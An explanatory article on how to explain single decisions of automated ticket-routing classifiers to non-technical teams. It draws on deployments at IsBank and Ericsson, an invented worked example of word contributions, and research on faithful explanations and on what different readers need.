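# Explaining individual automated classifier decisions to non-technical teams

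## What it means to explain one decision of a classifier

A classifier is a program that puts each case it receives into one of several categories. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, banks to flag customers for a closer look, and large IT departments to decide which team must handle a fault report. Explaining one such decision means saying why the classifier put that case in that category, in a form that someone affected by the result can use. That person is often a help-desk clerk, a team lead or a customer, and has usually never built a classifier.

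The main example below is the ticket, a written report of a fault or request that some team must resolve. A ticket sent to a team that cannot resolve it is a misassignment.

People can write the sorting rules by hand. Aktas and Yilmaz (2020), in *Automated Issue Assignment*, describe how the help desk of IsBank, Turkey's largest private bank, used spreadsheets that matched keywords to software teams until an automatic system called IssueTAG replaced them. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, explain that handwritten rules break easily when products and teams change, which is one reason most classifiers learn from past cases instead. The learning program receives many old cases, each labeled with its correct category, and looks for features that distinguish the categories. At IsBank, the correct category for an old ticket was the team that had closed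 it. People can also ask a large language model to categorize the text, though Jurafsky and Martin warn that such a model may be unable to explain its choice.

### From words to a score

The simplest way to turn a text into numbers is to count its words. The program lists every word in the archive of past tickets and records how often each one occurs in the new ticket. This representation is called a "bag of words" because it ignores word order. *Scoring, term weighting and the vector space model* (2009), a textbook chapter on search, gives the example of "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary", which have identical representations.

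Raw counts treat all words alike, and for routing that is a poor start. A word like "problem" turns up everywhere and tells nobody which team to call. The usual remedy is tf-idf, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". Term frequency, tf, is the number of times the word t occurs in the document d. Inverse document frequency, idf, is the logarithm of N, the number of documents in the archive, divided by df, the number of documents that contain the word. The value of the word in the document is the product of the two:

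tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

A word therefore gets a high value when this document repeats it and few others contain it. The textbook chapter gives figures for a Reuters collection of 806,791 documents, using base-10 logarithms. The word "auto" occurs in 6,723 documents and has an idf of 2.08, while the more common "car" occurs in 18,165 and has an idf of 1.65. A word that occurs in every document has an idf of log 1, or zero, so it adds nothing to the calculation however often a ticket repeats it.

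The classifier then has to weigh these values against each other. A linear classifier holds one weight for every pair of word and team. It multiplies each word's value by the weight, adds up the products and adds a starting value, which textbooks call the bias:

score(team, d) = starting value(team) + sum over all words t of weight(team, t) × tf-idf(t, d)

The classifier assigns the ticket to the team with the highest score. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) gives the same prediction rule for any set of categories. Training adjusts the weights so that the right team tends to get the highest score on past tickets. Each team has its own weights, so the same word can raise one team's score and lower another's. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of classifying reviews, an exclamation mark has a weight of 3.5 for "positive", 3.1 for "negative" and −5.3 for "neutral".

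Aktas and Yilmaz compared methods on real tickets from IsBank. A linear classifier on tf-idf values trained in less than four minutes and assigned 80% of the test tickets to the right team. Combinations of several classifiers took half an hour or more to train and assigned at most 79% correctly.

### A ticket that went to the wrong team

In this invented example, a company with two teams, Mobile and Loans, receives a ticket that reads "loan payment error on mobile screen". The table breaks each team's score into contributions. A contribution is the amount by which one input, here a word, raised or lowered a category's score in one case. In a linear classifier, it is the input's weight times its value.

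| Input | Mobile | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| loan | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| payment | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| error | 0 | 0 |
| mobile | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| screen | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| starting value | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Total** | **1.2** | **1.0** |

Mobile has the higher total, so the ticket goes to Mobile. Loans should have had it.

To see where an entry comes from, suppose one past ticket in a hundred contains "mobile". The word occurs once in this ticket, so its value is 1 × log 100, or 2.0. Multiplying that by the word's weight gives +1.2 for Mobile (weight 0.6) and −0.4 for Loans (weight −0.2). The entry for "error" is zero because every ticket in this invented archive contains the word. "On" is missing because these programs commonly remove filler words before counting.

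The classifier counted "loan" as strong evidence for Loans, and this is the largest single number in the table. It still chose another team, because "mobile" and "screen" together outweighed "loan" by 0.2. A human clerk would probably have read "loan payment error" as the fault and "on mobile screen" as where somebody noticed it. That reading depends on word order, which the bag of words discards. Designers can add pairs of neighbouring words as extra inputs, and "loan payment" might then have changed the decision.

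For simplicity, the example assumes that removing a word leaves the contributions of the other words unchanged. Without "payment", Mobile drops to 1.1 and Loans to 0.7, and nothing else changes. Many real systems, however, divide every value in a document by the document's overall length (the square root of the sum of the squared values), so that long texts do not score high merely for being long. In a document of four words with equal values, each word then has a value of 0.5, and removing one raises the other three to about 0.58. In more complicated classifiers, the effect of one word can depend on which other words are present, and rescaling cannot correct for this. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, list the independence of contributions among the assumptions that underlie research on explanations, but they take care not to endorse it.

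### One decision or the whole model

The table is a local explanation, an account of why the classifier made one particular decision. A global explanation would describe the model as a whole, showing which words it associates with which teams and how strongly. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found nobody who had deployed a global technique, though some had studied them in research.

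Size must be part of the reason for explaining one decision rather than the whole model. IsBank's model covered 62 teams and took up 588 megabytes. Aktas and Yilmaz call such models not human-readable. The method only multiplies and adds, but there are too many weights for anyone to read. A single ticket involves only the few weights for its own words. A list of the strongest words for Mobile would not explain the decision either. "App" might head that list, but it had no part in the decision because it does not occur in the ticket.

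A local explanation applies only to the case it explains. This one table doesn't show whether the word "screen" sends loan tickets to the wrong team once a year or ten times a day.

In a linear classifier, each feature adds its own term to the score, and that term is the feature's contribution. When the score is not a simple sum, methods such as LIME and Shapley values estimate the contributions.

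### Explaining is not justifying

A team lead at Mobile who asks "why did we get this?" may want either an explanation or a justification. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes a definition in which an explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" The prediction for the invented ticket can be explained but not justified, because it was wrong.

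Conversely, under the definition that *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts, a justification gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. A manager could defend sending the ticket to Loans by pointing out that Loans handles repayments, without looking at the classifier.

Lawyers have long distinguished explaining a decision from justifying it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. The distinction matters more for a flagged customer than for a ticket. A customer who reads that three missed payments raised the risk score can still fairly ask why missed payments should count, who approved the rule and how to correct a wrong entry. Feature contributions don't provide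 this information, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states that they do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. For a ticket, an explanation is often enough, because the receiving team can judge whether the work belongs to it.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can also go wrong in a way that its reader has no means of noticing. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping two qualities apart. An explanation is faithful if it is true to what drove the classifier's decision. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Here are two candidates for the invented ticket:

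- "The words 'mobile' and 'screen' lifted Mobile's score above that of Loans."
- "The ticket went to Mobile because the customer could not complete a payment in the app."

The sentence about the customer reads better, but its central word, "payment", counted against the decision on balance, because it added 0.1 to the score for Mobile and 0.3 to the score for Loans. A team lead might well accept the sentence anyway and start looking for a bug in the app. The sentence about the two words is clumsy and leaves out the 0.5 that "loan" took off Mobile's score, but what it says is consistent with the arithmetic, and it gives the people who maintain the system something to fix.

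In Jacovi and Goldberg's own, higher-stakes example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. Asking the judge whether the explanation seems right would not help, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

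Explanations can improve people's work even when they are false, so better results don't show that an explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their results would improve, even though none of the highlights showed how the system reached its answer. The example is contrived, but the same reasoning applies to any explanation that happens to look better when the classifier is right.

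Perfect faithfulness is probably unrealistic, because any explanation shorter than the model loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. For a linear classifier, that is fairly easy to check, since the contributions must add up to the score. Language models have no equivalent sum, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes checking faithfulness as an open problem because researchers rely on indirect tests whose conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

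### Who the explanation is for

Bhatt and colleagues use "stakeholder" broadly, for anyone who wants a model explained, reads the explanation or is affected by the model's decisions. Here, a non-technical stakeholder is someone who uses or is affected by the decisions and has no training in machine learning. This definition can include software engineers. IsBank ranked its staff by technical skill, with 50 mostly non-technical help-desk clerks at Level 1, 30 application support staff at Level 2 and the software engineers at Level 3. A Level 3 engineer may know the payment code thoroughly but not know what a tf-idf value is. When a ticket is misassigned, that engineer needs much the same help as a clerk.

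The table of contributions still has to be turned into an explanation that its readers can understand. Aktas and Yilmaz require that explanations at IsBank be easy for non-technical staff to understand and use the words of the ticket itself. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) similarly says that, in credit scoring, companies should not copy the technical language of explanation methods into what they tell customers.

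Turning the table into something a clerk can use takes five steps: identify the question, compute the reasons, put them into words, test the words on readers, and deliver them where the readers work. Bhatt and colleagues likewise advise organisations to establish who wants an explanation and why before choosing a technique. An organisation that starts by computing the reasons, because the software is available, may produce an accurate table of contributions for Mobile when the clerk only wanted to know which team to try next.

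## Why teams ask for reasons once the classifier is running

Most research on automatic ticket routing tests programs on old tickets, counting how often a program picks the team that closed each one. This is a sensible way to compare programs, but no team receives the tickets, so nobody complains. Two companies, IsBank in Turkey and the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson, have described what happened with live tickets. At both, teams that received the wrong tickets began to ask why.

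### IssueTAG at IsBank

IsBank's software comes from its subsidiary Softtech, where around fifty development teams maintain several hundred products. Before 2018, a help-desk clerk who could not solve a problem wrote a ticket and chose one of these teams to receive it. If the choice was wrong, the ticket usually went back to the help desk for a clerk to reassign, and some tickets bounced back and forth for a while. Aktas and Yilmaz report that this caused friction between the clerks and the application support staff, who work in the development teams and are typically the first to look at a new ticket.

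Softtech first introduced IssueTAG as a button on the clerks' screen. A clerk who pressed it saw which team the classifier suggested and could accept or change the suggestion. After three months, the staff trusted the system enough for Softtech to automate the assignments. Since 12 January 2018, IssueTAG has assigned every new ticket, about 380 a day.

Two rules changed at the same time. Clerks could no longer change an assignment. Their own managers had proposed this, and the help desk was glad to hand over a job that took new clerks months to learn. Teams that received a ticket by mistake also had to reroute it themselves instead of returning it to the help desk. Softtech's process specialists had noticed that the classifier mostly confused teams that worked on related products, so they reasoned that a team that received a ticket by mistake would often know where it belonged.

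IssueTAG was slightly less accurate than the clerks, sending 83.1% of tickets to the right team on an average day, compared with their 86.4%. With 380 tickets a day, that means about 64 misassignments instead of 52. It still saved the help desk about five person-months of work a year, since a clerk had needed some 30 seconds to choose a team for each ticket. Teams also closed tickets sooner. Aktas and Yilmaz compared the two months before the launch with the two months after it, and the mean time from opening to closing fell from 3.26 to 2.61 days. Because the new rules started together with the classifier, this comparison can't separate the classifier's effect from the effect of no longer sending misassigned tickets back to the help desk.

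Nobody had objected to IssueTAG before the launch. Shortly afterwards, the project team received several phone calls from people who demanded to know why IssueTAG had assigned them certain tickets, especially tickets that belonged elsewhere. The project team had not expected this and later built a function that shows which words in a ticket influenced its assignment. Aktas and Yilmaz do not count or quote the calls, so their account shows that some teams wanted reasons but not how many.

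Fourteen of the 30 application support staff answered a survey about the system as a whole. All 14 would recommend IssueTAG to other companies, and 11 agreed that it was useful. Most complaints were about misassigned tickets. One respondent blamed certain keywords for the wrong tickets reaching the team, and another suggested that the system should explain the keywords behind an assignment. Somebody also wanted the system to ignore general words such as "problem". Tf-idf already gives such words very little weight, so this respondent may well have been wrong about the cause of the errors.

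### TRR at Ericsson

Borg, Jonsson and colleagues (2022), in *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice*, describe a rougher rollout at Ericsson. They analysed tickets from April 2019 to February 2022 and interviewed nine employees. Two of the nine had developed the system and became co-authors, so this is an insider's account, but it reports the complaints in some detail.

The system, TRR (Trouble Report Routing), handles tickets about 4G and 5G network equipment. Thousands of engineers in several countries work on these products, which Ericsson divides into more than 20 modules. Each module is roughly one layer of the technology, and several teams maintain it. High-level modules deal with applications, and low-level ones with radio technology and hardware. The largest module has over 1,000 engineers. Before TRR, a few very senior engineers called coordinators met every morning to decide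 which module should start work on each new unclaimed ticket.

In 2017 a developer got the job of turning a research prototype into a product and was told it would take two weeks. For the next year or so, TRR only added suggestions to tickets. It was right about half the time, while the manual process was right 75–78% of the time. A manager threatened to close the project unless accuracy reached 70% by November 2018. It did not, and Ericsson put the project on hold. The developers rescued it by having TRR assign a ticket by itself only if its confidence in one module was above a threshold, and leaving all other tickets to the coordinators. TRR made its first automatic assignment in April 2019.

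TRR eventually routed about 30% of tickets on its own, and about 75% of those went to the module that ended up resolving them. People had similar accuracy, although they also handled the tickets for which TRR had low confidence.

Engineers resolved the automatically routed tickets about 21% faster. Comparing plain averages could have overstated TRR's benefit, because tickets that are easy to route may also be easy to fix. Borg and colleagues therefore adjusted for the classifier's uncertainty, using a diagram of causes that they worked out with Ericsson's experts. The estimate depends on that diagram being accurate. Some of the gain comes from tickets no longer waiting for the coordinators. TRR once routed a North American ticket at four in the morning, Central European Time, and a team in Asia picked it up within an hour. Under the old procedure, the ticket would probably have waited until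 mid-morning in Europe, and the Asian team would have started on it a day later.

Teams complained anyway. Three interviewees remembered misassignments that had set off angry emails or similar protests, and a TRR developer recalled one that included the words "This machine is always wrong!" A project manager who had been the system's main champion inside the company said such tickets were so frustrating because the team had no human to contact, and "You just cannot fight a machine."

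Borg and colleagues were struck by the contrast with IsBank, where nobody had objected, and attributed it mainly to Ericsson's size and the complexity of its products. The research methods may also have contributed. Aktas and Yilmaz relied on informal discussions and a short questionnaire, whereas the Ericsson interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, which gave people more time to raise objections.

### What a misassignment costs the team that receives it

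In the invented example, the ticket "loan payment error on mobile screen" went to Mobile but should have gone to Loans. Someone at Mobile has to read it, try a payment in the app, work out that the app is only displaying an error from the loan system, and find a team that will take the ticket. Mobile then asks "why did we get this?" because it has just lost an hour, while Loans has not seen the ticket and has no reason to ask.

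At Ericsson the loss could be much larger. A line manager at a high-level module put it at five to ten hours for every wrongly routed ticket. A maintenance leader at a low-level module said the time goes into finding the faulty module. His engineers can establish that the fault is not in their own module, but they have to bring in people from several others to find out where it is. One respondent in the IsBank survey described similar delays in rerouting a ticket when the team did not know who should have it, or when the other team refused to take it.

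*Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 234 papers on sorting and assigning tickets, also reports that repeated reassignment delays the solution and leaves users less satisfied. The review is discussing manual assignment, but a team that must pass on a ticket loses the same time whether a person or a classifier sent it. The review also calls explainable methods a pressing need, though it bases this on how complicated the task is rather than on what receiving teams have asked for.

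At Ericsson, TRR saved time for some people but added work for others. Before TRR, many tickets started at the top layer and were passed down, so high-level modules handled many that weren't theirs. The line manager estimated that TRR saved her module up to 50 hours a week. Both interviewees from the low-level module said their workload had grown. The project manager who championed TRR had also found other tools harder to introduce when one person had to spend 15 minutes to save someone else a full day.

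The modules' preferred settings show the same pattern. Each module could choose how confident TRR had to be before automatically sending it a ticket. The line manager was content with about 50%, because she expected most of those tickets to end up with her anyway. She said other modules asked for 98% or 99%. That was a reasonable demand for a module that gained little from automatic routing and lost a lot from each error.

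Accuracy explains only part of the difference in attitude. From the summer of 2020, TRR was right on 65–85% of the tickets it sent to the low-level module. For the two high-level modules in the study, it was right on 75–100% of tickets for one and an average of about 80% for the other. But the classifier predicts which module will finally resolve a ticket, which is not always the one that should look at it first. Low-level engineers often need an analysis from the layers above before they can do anything, so a ticket that skips those layers can count as a correct assignment and still reach people who cannot work on it.

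Conversely, a sensible first assignment at IsBank could count as an error, because when several teams had to work on a ticket in turn, the last one typically closed it. A team that asks why it received a ticket may therefore be complaining about something the developers would not consider a mistake.

### Nobody to ask

Both companies had misassigned tickets before the classifier was launched. In 2017, IsBank moved part of its core banking system to new technology, and three other teams took over the duties of one team. For the next two and a half months, the clerks assigned only 81.9% of tickets correctly, slightly worse than IssueTAG's later average. Aktas and Yilmaz mention friction over the clerks' mistakes, but the demand for explanations surprised them only after the launch. The number of errors alone cannot explain this. Perhaps teams had always asked for reasons and the clerks had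 answered them, since a clerk can say which keyword in the spreadsheet pointed to the team or admit to guessing.

A clerk can also learn from the answer. A clerk who hears on Monday that a new kind of fault belongs to Loans can send Tuesday's tickets there. A trained classifier doesn't change until somebody retrains it, which happened every month at IsBank and, eventually, every week at Ericsson. A line manager at the low-level module said that when a new type of fault appeared, his engineers might get five similar tickets within a few days, all wrong in exactly the same way. He said people then stopped asking about the ticket and asked why the company had such a system at all.

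During one sensitive period at Ericsson before TRR, an administrator's job was to announce routing decisions and deal with objections. When TRR took over part of the work, the coordinators were relieved. One said of the modules that "they don't hate us as much", and another was pleased to avoid discussions that were "sometimes endless". But the modules no longer had the person they used to argue with.

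According to the low-level line manager, other engineers also began pointing to TRR's prediction and insisting that his module examine a ticket more closely, even if the prediction was wrong. An explanation would at least give the receiving team something to answer. If the Mobile team learns that the words "mobile" and "screen" decided the assignment, it can reply that they only describe where the customer noticed the error. Without an explanation, it can do little more than repeat that the ticket is not its own.

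Engineers at Ericsson partly filled the gap when they began writing their own comments next to TRR's predictions, explaining why a ticket belonged elsewhere. When they expected a ticket to be wrongly sent to their module, they added a short analysis before it arrived. One of the developers thought this helped, because it is easier to redirect a ticket before a team has started work on it.

### What teams have to answer for

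A misassigned ticket is more unwelcome when a team is judged by how many tickets it closes. At Softtech, the number of tickets closed was an important performance measure for both the application support staff and the development teams. Company policy also required the team that solved the problem to close the ticket, so a team got no credit for time spent on a ticket that belonged to someone else. Aktas and Yilmaz mention the measure to show that their accuracy figures are reliable. They do not link it to the phone calls, so the connection is an inference, though a plausible one.

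At Ericsson the pressure came from the budget. The maintenance leader at the low-level module said that an accuracy of 80% was "not good enough yet" because he had very limited money for tickets and the company was discussing a further cut. Classifying a fault as one that stops operations could affect people even more directly, because the engineers responsible then had to work through the weekend. The project manager who had championed automatic routing thought it would be suicidal to automate that decision as well.

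Neither study describes a time limit that managers set for a team's tickets, or a service-level agreement (a promise to deal with a ticket within a fixed period). To evaluate the classifiers, the researchers in both studies measured how long tickets took, but this does not show that managers judged the teams by the same figures.

Neither study documents a team that passed on tickets to protect its figures, though there are hints of something similar. The IsBank respondent wrote of teams that refused responsibility, and a TRR developer described the low-level module as a "fortress" that tended to push everything back. The developer added that this module was constantly dealing with urgent problems and had to support an enormous range of old products. A team may refuse a ticket because it is protecting its numbers, because it has too much to do, or because it is right about the ticket. Long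 chains of refusals were unusual at Ericsson, where 81% of tickets changed hands no more than twice and 7% did so five times or more.

Time limits would probably make teams more anxious about misassigned tickets, but it is less obvious that they would make teams want explanations. A team defending itself over a late ticket needs to show when the ticket arrived and who had it before. Softtech's tracking system already stored every reassignment. Knowing which words drove the classifier's decision doesn't help with that defence, but it is useful when the team wants to stop similar tickets from being sent to it.

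### Unexpected results

People may also ask about a result simply because they didn't expect it. Psychologists call this an expectation violation, and they can study it in experiments that exclude workplace factors such as budgets, rival teams and missing colleagues.

The experiments closest to ticket routing used programs that sort texts into categories. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, presented people with scenarios involving such a program and asked what kind of explanation they would prefer. When the result matched their expectations, most wanted no explanation, and the others wanted to know which features of the text had led to it. When it did not match, preferences changed and people agreed less with one another. Those who answered in their own words slightly favoured an account of how the system had worked internally, while those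 who chose from a list were more divided.

The situations in *The challenges* were imagined, so nobody had to deal with the consequences of a wrong result. In *That's (not) the output I expected!* (2021), 181 people saw outputs of a text classifier together with explanations. Explaining why the classifier had chosen a category worked well for results that people expected. For unexpected results, neither this explanation nor one of why it had chosen that category instead of another seemed appropriate. People who saw unexpected results had the most reason to ask for an explanation, but they were also the hardest to satisfy, at least with the explanations in this study.

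Neither experiment separates bad surprises from good ones, but researchers from Penn State and other universities did so with an invented dating site, in a study for the April 2026 issue of *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, 227 single people answered questions about themselves and read that the site normally produced five "Top Picks". They then received five, two or ten. People who got the promised five trusted the system without an explanation. Those who got ten trusted it more if a simple explanation came with the result, while those who got two needed a more detailed one. Any surprise therefore made people want some explanation, and a disappointing one made them want more. A dating site is very different from a help desk, though, and a missing match doesn't take up its user's working time.

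Joseph Walther, one of the researchers, suggests that people may question a machine more freely than a person, since asking someone to account for their behaviour can be intrusive and awkward. That might help to explain the calls at IsBank. It fits Ericsson less well, because engineers there seem to have felt fairly free to challenge the coordinators.

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues measured this surprise in an experiment led by Saarland University researchers and published in 2026 as *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. In it, 218 people rated six job applicants. For each applicant, they saw a CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate and three 40% too low. Participants then rated how far each score was from what they had expected, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.7 for accurate scores and 3.4 for wrong ones. Average trust in the algorithm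 was 3.0 with accurate scores and 2.5 with wrong ones, and in the statistical analysis the difference in surprise accounted for the whole difference in trust. Participants' own ratings of the applicants, out of 100, differed from the algorithm's by an average of 15 points when its scores were accurate and 27 when they were wrong.

The analysis is less conclusive than it sounds because participants reported their surprise and their trust together, so it is hard to be sure that one caused the other. Hunsicker and colleagues also acknowledge that they gave surprise its central role only while writing the paper. Still, the experiment shows that people can recognise a wrong result if they have something to compare it with, as the participants did with the CVs. A receiving team has the ticket and knows its own products, so it will often see at once that a ticket belongs elsewhere. A help-desk clerk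 is in a weaker position because they may not know which of fifty teams is responsible.

Half the participants also saw a bar chart of the reasons for each score. People with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people without, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to help people notice them. The experiment did not test whether anyone wanted an explanation, but the result matters to a company about to provide one. A team that receives convincing reasons along with a misassigned ticket might spend longer on it before passing it on.

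### Reasons after bad news

*To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis of research on organisations, combines results from 54 independent samples. Explanations strongly affected how fair people considered a decision and how they responded to it, for example whether they cooperated or retaliated. Explanations helped more when the outcome was unfavourable. They also helped more when they were excuses, which point to circumstances the decision-maker could not fully control, than when they were justifications.

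A misassigned ticket is an unfavourable outcome for the team that receives it, so the finding fits the phone calls at IsBank. It also casts doubt on one reply from Ericsson's developers. The low-level module's team once rejected a ticket because it had come from TRR and not from the human coordinators. The developers responded with extensive statistics on the accuracy of both, which were a justification of the system and gave the team no information about that ticket.

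An explanation closer to an excuse would suit the invented ticket better. Mobile could learn from it that the words "mobile" and "screen" outweighed "loan", and that the classifier ignores word order and so could not distinguish the fault from the place where someone noticed it. This acknowledges the error and gives a cause that the system's maintainers can address.

The meta-analysis appeared in 2003, when the explanations presumably came from managers and other people, and teams may react differently to reasons from a program. It also measured the effects of explanations, not how often people ask for them. Excuses can calm people down even when they are false. Mobile might have been just as satisfied to hear that the customer had described the problem badly, although the six words of the ticket were accurate and the classifier had given them the wrong weight.

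### When nobody wants a reason

Teams often do not ask for reasons. About five out of six tickets at IsBank reached the right team, and the phone calls were mostly about the rest. At Ericsson, none of the nine interviewees considered the lack of explanations a major problem, although most could remember an assignment that had seemed strange. One of the three coordinators believed that TRR only made recommendations, and another was unsure whether it assigned tickets by itself, although it had been doing so for more than two years. The only change they would have noticed was a shorter list of tickets at the morning meeting, which would have given them little reason to ask how it happened.

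Two of the nine interviewees said outright that they did not want to know how TRR reached its predictions. One was a coordinator. The other was the maintenance leader at the low-level module, who was TRR's harshest critic. He said that if he could rely on an accuracy of at least 85%, "the intelligence behind that is not so interesting for us to know", but TRR's accuracy for his module was mostly below that level.

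His position has merit. A correct assignment spares the team both wasted time and questions, whereas an explanation comes after the ticket has gone to the wrong place. A company with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on accuracy first. But 85% accuracy would still leave 57 misassignments a day at IsBank's volume, and IssueTAG's average over its first year and a half was only two percentage points lower. Further improvement would make questions rarer, but it could also make each remaining error more surprising to teams that had come to expect the right tickets, though neither company tested this.

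## Deciding who needs an explanation and what it must answer

When someone at Mobile asks "why did we get this?", the right answer depends on what that person plans to do next. An engineer who wants to get rid of the ticket needs different information from a manager who wants to prevent the next one. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop where 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers discussed such problems. One policymaker complained that technical work on explanation had no clear objective, because it didn't specify what was being explained, to whom or why.

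For a misassigned ticket, the question usually stands for one of five requests.

| Request | What answers it | Answer for the invented ticket |
|---|---|---|
| What drove the decision? | The inputs that counted most, and their direction | "Mobile" and "screen" added 1.8 to Mobile's score, and "loan" took off 0.5. |
| Why us and not them? | A comparison of two teams' scores | "Mobile" and "screen" favoured Mobile over Loans by 2.3. "Loan" and "payment" favoured Loans by 2.1. |
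| What would have changed it? | A small change to the ticket that leads to another team | Without "screen", Loans wins by 1.1 to 0.6. |
| Is it an error? | The judgement of someone who knows the products | Yes. The fault is in the loan system, and the app only displays it. |
| Who will fix it? | A name and a procedure | Mobile passes the ticket to Loans, and the classifier's maintainers use the correction when they next retrain it. |

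Asking people what they would do with the answer is the quickest way to find out which request they are making. The reply "send it back" points to the last two rows, and "write clearer tickets" points to the third.

### Three requests about the classifier

An account of what drove the decision can mislead someone who wanted a comparison between two teams. "Payment" belongs on a list of words that helped Mobile, although it helped Loans more. The difference is larger for "loan", which took only 0.5 off Mobile's score but moved the gap between the teams by 1.9, more than any other word. A receiving team usually has a particular other team in mind, so it probably wants the comparison most often.

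However, the person asking has to name the alternative team for the comparison. This is easy when there are only two teams. With IsBank's 62, the program could compare the top-ranked team with the runner-up, but the runner-up may be just as wrong, and a team that doesn't know where the ticket belongs can't suggest a better comparison.

Asking what would have changed the decision gives the clerk poor advice here, even though it seems to tell people what to do differently. Leaving out "screen" would have correctly sent the ticket to Loans, but it would also have removed a detail that the engineer who repairs the error may need, since the customer did see it on a mobile screen. In their interviews, Bhatt and colleagues also found that it is hard to find changes that are feasible in the real world, and that many techniques use crude approximations.

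### Two requests that need people

An explanation of the classifier cannot show that the ticket went to the wrong team. The arithmetic is correct, and recognising the error takes knowledge of the products, which neither the six words nor the weights contain. An explanation can still raise suspicion, because an engineer who sees that "screen" outweighed "loan" may well guess what happened.

A confidence figure can also help, within limits. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues warn that the probabilities many classifiers attach to their answers are unreliable, especially for cases unlike those in the training data. A company should check these figures against results before showing them. If the classifier is 80% confident about each of a hundred tickets, it should be right about roughly eighty of them. Even then, the figure can't show whether a particular ticket is one the classifier got wrong.

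*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* treats explaining as work that several people share. In this 2026 study, a program flags unusual pump readings. Service technicians, perhaps with the engineers who develop the pumps, help determine whether a reading signals a serious problem or is rare but normal, and they need time to do this. For the invented ticket, the equivalent is a short conversation between an engineer from Mobile and one from Loans. A list of words can't replace that conversation.

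"Who will fix it?" asks who will reroute the ticket and who will correct the classifier, which may need changes so that it stops making the same mistake. Under IsBank's rules, the team that received the ticket had to reroute it. Teams won't welcome that answer unless it comes with a suggested destination. Correcting the classifier requires a named person who collects corrections and can say when the next retraining will take place.

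Explaining a result may achieve little if nobody can change it. One workshop participant described government officials who check whether farmers comply with rules. Those who could not override the model's prediction for a particular farmer grew sceptical of its usefulness. They wanted to question and correct the model.

### Separating the reader from the request

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues against deriving people's needs from their jobs, as a company would if it wrote one explanation for engineers, one for managers and one for customers. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a medical model's output, but they know different things and may want different things from it. One person's needs can also change from week to week.

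Their framework therefore describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (learned through education), instrumental (knowing how to use tools) or personal (gained from experience), and each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider surroundings. An engineer at Mobile who remembers every fault in the app since 2019 has personal knowledge of the subject, so an explanation for this engineer can use product names freely.

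The framework arranges needs in three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below these are seven objectives:

- improving the model
- complying with rules
- acting on an output
- justifying an action
- learning how one's data is used
- learning about the subject
- contesting a decision

The bottom level consists of five tasks, such as assessing whether a single prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. For example, an engineer deciding whether to start work on a ticket and an engineer trying to reject it both need to know how reliable the assignment is.

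Suresh and colleagues checked the framework against 58 papers about such systems and their users, so it reflects what researchers had written about more than what people ask at a help desk. The closest it comes to "who will fix it?" is contesting a decision. It is mainly useful in practice as a warning that a job title is only a first guess about what someone needs, so the company still has to ask them.

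### Five readers of one ticket

**The receiving team** wants the comparison with Loans and a place to send the ticket. It is less certain how much else the team will read. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, studied a similar question at REHAU, which planned a program to recommend machine settings to operators in a German plastics plant. Two senior employees who had started as operators said that operators preferred short texts of two or three sentences and had no use for graphs or dashboards. One of them thought explanations should appear only on request. All four people in the main interviews ruled out mathematical formulae.

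No current operators took part, so these are supervisors' and data specialists' views of what other people need, and the program did not yet exist. The advice is still plausible for a busy team. One supervisor also said that tailoring explanations to each operator would make life harder for the team leaders and engineers who come to help. Similarly, Mobile and Loans should be looking at the same explanation when they dispute a ticket.

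**The team's manager** cares less about one ticket than about whether it is part of a pattern. Interviewees at REHAU expected production managers to want to know why errors occurred so that they could prevent them, and to prefer high-level dashboards to explanations of single predictions. Mobile's manager needs a count of the loan tickets that arrived this month because of the word "screen".

**The clerk who wrote the ticket** can use an explanation of what would have changed the decision, provided it is a change clerks should make. "Name the product in which the fault occurred" is better guidance than "avoid the word 'screen'", though the maintainers would have to test whether it improves the routing. Clerks at IsBank could no longer change an assignment, so they controlled only the wording of the ticket.

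**The customer** wants to pay off a loan, so they need to hear "Your report is now with the loans team" rather than see word weights. Many people never ask how a system sorts things for them. An engineer interviewed for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) said that only one person, an interested student, got in touch about a news organisation's article recommender in the first year after its introduction. But a customer whom a classifier has flagged as a risk is in a very different position and may have a legal right to reasons.

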